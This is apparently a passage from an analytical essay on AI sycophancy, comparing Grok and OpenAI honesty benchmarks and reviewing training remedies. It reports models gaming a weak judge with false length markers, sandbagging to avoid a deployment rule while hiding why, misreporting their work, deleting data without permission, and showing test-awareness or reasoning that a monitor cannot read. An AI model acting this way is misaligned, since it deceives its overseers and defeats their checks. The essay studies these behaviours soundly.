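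Grok did better on a test from outside the company. Grok 4.20 had the highest non-hallucination rate on the 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience, roughly 78%, according to AI CERTs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also reports much better calibration on very hard exam questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with large gaps weighted more heavily, fell from 58 points for Grok 4 to 19 for Grok 4.20.

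xAI uses MASK to test honesty under pressure. The next table shows the results and how often a user's wrong suggestion led Grok away from the right answer. Where xAI tested two versions of a model, the table shows both results.

| Model | Lied under pressure | Followed a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 46%, 49% | 19%, 23% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% | 3%, 4% |
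| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 0.67% | 0.01% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 1.90% | 0.04% |

Grok 4.1 was worse than Grok 4 on both measures, even though xAI reports in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that honesty training made the model lie less often. Presumably xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with an earlier stage of the same model. For Grok 4.20, xAI used an AI judge to lower the reward for deceptive and sycophantic answers, but suggested that the model might be more honest because it follows instructions better, rather than because of this training.

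We can't conclude much from the very large drop after April 2026, because SpaceXAI changed the grading so that a false answer no longer counts as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That is defensible, but many of MASK's examples pressure a model by giving it a role, so the new rule could account for most of the drop. SpaceXAI did not publish scores for OpenAI's models on this version of the test. It also replaced the sycophancy test with an internal one.

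SpaceXAI also reports results from its FalseClaimBench, which tests whether a model that has been working on a computer truthfully reports what it did, the problem Patel raised with Musk. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison didn't include an OpenAI model.

### Different answers for different users

A model can state a fact correctly and still adjust the rest of its answer to suit the user. xAI tested this by adding opposite user beliefs to real questions. For example, it asked what Grok thought of UFO sightings, once as a user who believed aliens are real and once as a user who believed they aren't. Grok 4.20's answers to the two versions differed substantially in 35% of pairs, and Grok 4's in 36%. Some of those differences may only have been in tone or emphasis. Still, a truth-seeking model should tell a believer and a sceptic much the same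 thing, and the 4% in the table above doesn't reflect this problem. The two newer cards don't include the test.

Tests by others favour OpenAI's models over Grok. Anthropic, which competes with xAI and OpenAI, found Grok 4.20 noticeably more sycophantic than its own and OpenAI's recent models (*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, 2026). Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London sent chatbots messages from imaginary users with delusions. Grok 4.1 often accepted the delusions and added to them, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.2 redirected the users (The Guardian, 2026). Grok seems to have improved since. In xAI's own test, the rate at which Grok validated users' delusions fell from 8% for Grok 4.1 to 2% for Grok 4.20.

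### Grok's political lean

In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) found that even Grok "cited left-leaning arguments more often, on average". According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, 40% of Grok 4.3's answers had only left-leaning arguments, 33% had only right-leaning ones, and 27% had both. With about 30 questions, that is roughly 12, 10 and 8 answers. A model with no lean would give at least 12 left-leaning answers out of 22 one-sided ones about four times in ten, so the result doesn't establish that Grok leans left. It does show that Grok leaned left much less than ChatGPT, which gave only left-leaning arguments twice as often.

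Mediaite called Grok and Google's Gemini "by far the most balanced", but only Gemini gave both sides in nearly every answer. Grok's answers were split roughly evenly between left and right, but 73% of them gave only one side, not much less than ChatGPT's 83%, so someone who asked a single question would usually have heard only one side. On trans rights, Grok gave only the right's side, which matches Musk's public position. In *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention. That one answer is weak evidence for it, since a third of Grok's answers gave only the right's side.

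AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that the Post limited answers to 30 words and queried the models through their developer APIs. The word limit left little room to present two sides, although Gemini did so. The test did not cover the version of Grok that replies to people on X, where xAI made its most political changes.

Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test of paired political requests, seven points more than GPT-5, according to *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. xAI's own results from July 2026 were less favourable, with Grok 4.5 showing bias in 20.4% of cases on a test of whether it framed facts to favour one side or gave opinions where it should have stayed neutral. SpaceXAI did not say which side benefited, and it published no comparable score for Grok 4.6.

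When the psychologist and commentator Jordan Peterson complained about Grok's left-wing answers, Musk replied that Grok had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", TechCentral reported. That may well be part of the explanation, but it weakens his case against OpenAI. If Grok can pick up a left-wing lean from the internet against its maker's wishes, ChatGPT could have picked one up the same way.

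### What a single product can establish

Grok shows that rejecting political correctness is not enough to make a model truthful. xAI rejected it openly, but Grok still misrepresented evidence, flattered users and followed instructions that protected its owner.

Comparing Grok with OpenAI's models can't establish that political correctness is harmless. The models differ in their training data, raters, standing instructions and exposure to posts on X, any of which could cause a difference in truthfulness. The lack of a clear difference in accuracy is also inconclusive, because most of the accuracy tests have little to do with politics.

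Musk could also reply that Grok is unfinished because it still learns from the internet he complains about. That is fair, but it means Grok's results can't yet confirm or refute his theory.

Comparing Grok's answers under different instructions is more informative, because the model stays largely the same. The New York Times did this for political lean. Researchers could test truthfulness the same way by counting the errors that one version of Grok makes about politically awkward facts with and without the instruction to be politically incorrect. That would test only the effect of instructions. To test training, xAI or OpenAI would have to train two copies of one base model with raters who differed only in what they had been told about offensive truths.

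## Ways to train on feedback without rewarding falsehood

There are several ways to train on human feedback while trying not to reward pleasing falsehoods. If they work, the problem is how companies have used feedback, more than feedback itself. But most of them require someone to know which answers are false, which is much easier for a question about a television's resolution than for a dispute about immigration.

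### A penalty for endorsing false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues, who worked out when training amplifies agreement, also calculated how large a penalty would stop it. Whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, the company subtracts an amount λ from its reward. The smallest λ that keeps agreement from rising above the starting model's rate is

λ = max(0, log(M₁ / M₀) / β),

where M₁ and M₀ are, as before, the averages of exp(βr) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. If training wouldn't have increased agreement anyway, the formula gives zero.

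In the earlier example, raters preferred agreement 62% of the time, and training at β = 2 raised agreement from 30% to 54%. A penalty λ of about 0.5 cancels the reward advantage of agreeing and keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with a few superb corrections, λ is 0.57 at β = 1 but zero at β = 2, because stronger training favors the superb corrections enough without a penalty. A company would therefore have to recalculate the penalty whenever it changed how hard it trains.

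The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same amount, so training still favours the better written of two agreeing answers or two corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the outcome of ordinary RLHF less than any other way of stopping agreement from rising. They did not train a model with it, so nobody knows whether it preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty would.

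Keeping agreement at its starting rate may not be enough, since Yang and colleagues found that small open models were already sycophantic before preference training. A larger penalty, λ = 1.5, would cut agreement in the first example to about 5%. But the company needs a detector to decide which answers count as agreement, and the detector's mistakes do more harm when the penalty is larger. If it labels sympathy as agreement, then "You were right to worry, but vaccines don't cause autism" loses 1.5 points, and the model learns to correct people coldly. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard for detectors to distinguish from mild endorsement, and that a model trained against a detector may exploit the detector's errors.

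*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) provides some experimental support for a similar penalty. The researchers trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Another model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems for users who said they really liked or really disliked the poem, and the researchers kept the comment with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the chosen comment depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less when the penalty was applied.

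Choosing among 32 finished comments tests the probe much less severely than reinforcement learning would, which could find answers that fool it. But nobody had to decide whether the poems were good, because the researchers only compared what the model told admirers with what it told critics. The same approach would be useful in politics, where a company could penalise a model for giving progressives and conservatives different facts about immigration without first deciding which facts are right.

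That would not catch falsehoods the model tells everybody. To penalise those, somebody would have to list them, and the list would be as open to political bias as the raters. On a moral question such as whether to abolish the death penalty, there may be no false belief to penalise.

Training that reduces sycophancy on one subject may also fail to reduce it on another. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier remedy that trained models on examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. It reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on questions about language research, but did not reduce it on political or philosophical questions.

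### Asking for the rating later

A rater who judges advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences the guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed collecting the rating after the rater has seen the consequences. In its virtual shop, much like the one described earlier, a customer who wants an 8K television reads the assistant's advice and decides what to buy. The customer rates the advice only after a simulation reveals whether the chosen television has 8K. The simulation doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so a false promise leads to a disappointed customer and a low rating.

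Language models played the customers and raters during training. Afterwards, 200 people tried either an assistant trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings given with hindsight.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
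| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for a company that relies on thumbs-up buttons. People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings would have given the company no reason to prefer the honest one.

Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. After training only in the shop, the hindsight model averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings. Its score on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, fell only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

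Political falsehoods rarely have consequences as clear as those of buying the wrong television, so someone who hears a comforting falsehood about crime may believe it for life. A simulation could show the user losing an argument to a person with the official figures, but only if the simulator has those figures. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator don't give the assistant a reason to distort its advice. But if the simulator reproduces a popular falsehood, the ratings will still reward it.

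Hindsight should work best for political forecasts, such as a claim that a new law will lower rents, because people can later check what happened to rents. Even then, they can disagree about whether the law caused the change. For personal moral advice, hindsight is useful but incomplete. A user who follows advice not to apologise may lose a friend and then rate the advice badly, but whether the user owed an apology doesn't depend on how the friend reacted.

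### Comparing a model's answers with its predictions

Even when nobody has an answer key, answers can be compared with one another. In 2004, Dražen Prelec designed a scoring rule for this called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. People usually expect a view to be more common if they hold it themselves, so a sincere answer is, on average, more common than the group predicts.

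Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this rule as a reward. They gave a model true-or-false questions accompanied by a user's opinion, and sampled 64 replies to each, so that the model supplied its own crowd. Each reply contained an answer and a prediction. The reward was

log(actual share of this answer / predicted share) + a score for the accuracy of the prediction.

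Suppose a user insists that a statement is true, but 60% of the replies call it false. Every reply also predicted that the replies would split evenly. For replies that say "false", the first part of the reward is log(0.6 / 0.5), or +0.18. For replies that say "true", it is log(0.4 / 0.5), or −0.22. Training therefore makes "false" more common, although nobody has told the model which answer is right.

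The outcome depends on the predictions. If the predicted share of "true" replies had been only 30%, the 40% that gave in to the user would have been more common than predicted and earned +0.29. A model that underestimates its own sycophancy is therefore rewarded for it at first. The score for prediction accuracy is meant to correct this by training the model to predict better.

On a test of 100 questions, adding the user's opinion changed a small open model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers also trained the same model by other methods that, unlike this one, used an answer key.

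| Training method | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Gain in accuracy under pressure | Computation (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum, no answer key | 4% | 13 points | 9.4 |
| Reward for the right answer | 5% | 17 points | 6.9 |
| Imitating right answers | 1% | 22 points | 0.1 |

Imitation worked best and needed about an eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum makes sense only where a company lacks correct answers to train on. Many political questions lack such answers, but there are reasons to doubt that the method would help much with them.

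The method didn't work reliably even on simple facts. On three of the other four models, the share of answers that changed with the user's opinion rose slightly under the ordinary prompt. On the fourth it fell, but only after Mytsyk and colleagues chose by hand a version from earlier in training, because the later ones gave the same answer with or without the user's opinion. It is also uncertain why the method reduces sycophancy when it does. Rewarding accurate predictions alone reduced it nearly as much as the full rule, although that part of the reward ignores whether the answer is sincere.

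A more basic problem is falsehoods that a model gives everyone. If all 64 replies contain the same falsehood and confidently predict it, every reply scores zero and the model learns nothing. Musk's accusation is about this case. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward pushes a model towards what it believes, and would preserve the error if that belief were wrong.

They also tested the method on longer conversations, including debates and questions based on stereotypes, and all five models held their positions longer on average. But in the debates, the score measured only whether the model stuck to its first answer. A model should sometimes change its mind when a user makes a good argument, and on many moral questions a good reply describes several positions instead of defending one.

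### Changing the raters or the question

A company can also try to collect better ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* recommends recruiting more representative groups of raters and checking before training that the data gives enough weight to cases where the user is wrong. On moral claims that people reasonably dispute, the lean towards the more agreeable answer was 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values. Nobody has trained otherwise identical models on the two datasets, so it isn't clear how much a chatbot would improve.

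A politically mixed group of raters would address Musk's complaint more directly than the other remedies do. Suppose left-leaning raters choose a falsehood that flatters their side over the truth 60% of the time, and right-leaning raters choose it 20% of the time. If four in five raters lean left, the group chooses the falsehood in 52% of comparisons. If the group is evenly split, it does so in 40%. At β = 4, a model that gave the falsehood 20% of the time before training would give it 26% of the time after training with the mostly left-leaning group, and 5% with the evenly split one. Mixing the raters would not help with a falsehood that both sides believe.

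Companies can also replace human raters with written rules and AI judges. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this approach, because it traces the bias to the people giving feedback. But Meta's experiment with rubrics showed that AI judges can reward sycophancy too. The people who write the rules would also gain the influence that raters have now.

### Answer keys and admitting ignorance

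When a question has a reliable answer key, a company can remove the reward for pleasing falsehoods by checking the model's answers against it. More political questions have such a key than people might expect from the public argument. For example, official statistics cover the poverty rate, the number of deportations and the murder rate. A company could train its model on thousands of such facts, including some that are awkward for each side.

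This would teach the model to state the figure correctly, but not to present it fairly. A model could give the right murder rate and then add caveats that always favour the same party, and a program that checked only the number would give it full marks. There is also no answer key for questions such as whether a country should admit more immigrants.

A company can also encourage a model to admit ignorance by deducting points for wrong answers during training, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and gave far fewer wrong answers, but the models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to abstain.

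Training a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure can backfire if raters decide what counts as wrong. Suppose a model knows an awkward fact, but raters mark it wrong half the time because they dislike it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, stating the fact earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. The model would learn to claim it doesn't know the fact. This training is therefore safest on questions with an answer key, and a company would have to check that the model didn't start evading political questions it could answer.

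### A separate reward for admitting faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a remedy that leaves the faulty reward in place but also trains the model to report honestly on its answer. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered a user, the researchers asked it for a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainty. A second reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

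In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. An equally weak judge scored the model's confessions, but during training the model came to admit nearly every failure.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this in terms of effort. On a hard programming task, an honest attempt might pass the tests 10% of the time and a trick 50%, so the trick earns more reward. Once the model has cheated, though, it can easily show how. Confessing honestly then earns more reward than denying it, if the confession convinces the judge 90% of the time and the denial 50%.

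Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions, so if the model broke them 40% of the time, it failed to confess about one breach in nine. OpenAI found that most of these failures came from real confusion. In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues reported that training made the model much more likely to admit a fault clearly. The exception was a test where the model could deliberately do badly to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. There it often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the most important part, its reason for giving them.

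Confessions could work better than most of these remedies on political and moral questions, because the training needs no answer key and a confession can address how the model answered instead of which side is right. After a one-sided reply against the death penalty, a model confessing honestly would admit that it left out the main arguments for keeping the penalty. If a model stated a politically acceptable falsehood and then confessed that it had internally represented the opposite as true, that would be good evidence for Musk's accusation. However, OpenAI's tests concentrated on cheating, scheming, instruction violations and hallucinations.

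However, a model that had come to believe a falsehood would have nothing to confess. Confessions also reveal bad answers without preventing them. If OpenAI punished answers because of what the model confessed, the model would have a reason to stop confessing. The company can still use confessions to find faults in its training and change the rewards that caused them.

### What OpenAI's recent models show

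OpenAI described GPT-5 as a significant advance in reducing hallucinations and sycophancy. Sycophancy persisted, and in October 2026 the company adjusted the GPT-6 model for free users to make it less flattering.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors and was less likely to repeat the reported one. This result is more convincing than one from trick questions because the conversations came from real use. But people report the errors they notice, so these reports would rarely include falsehoods that pleased the user.

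Astra was also more honest about its own work than GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often.

To see whether such gains carry over to ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks its employees had given its coding agent, with another model imitating the computer's responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Less serious flags, which include overstating confidence or success, fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. This is the best evidence that the improvement extends beyond tests, but it concerns programming at OpenAI, not what ChatGPT tells the public about politics.

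The improvement is harder to interpret because Astra sometimes showed awareness that it might be in a test. Its reasoning did so in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, though OpenAI found that the difference in serious flags remained when it excluded those tasks. In a separate evaluation by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Astra expressed this awareness in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

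The monitor judged the replayed tasks by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect. If models' reasoning continues to reveal less, confessions may become more useful, because in OpenAI's early tests they worked even when the model had written no reasoning.
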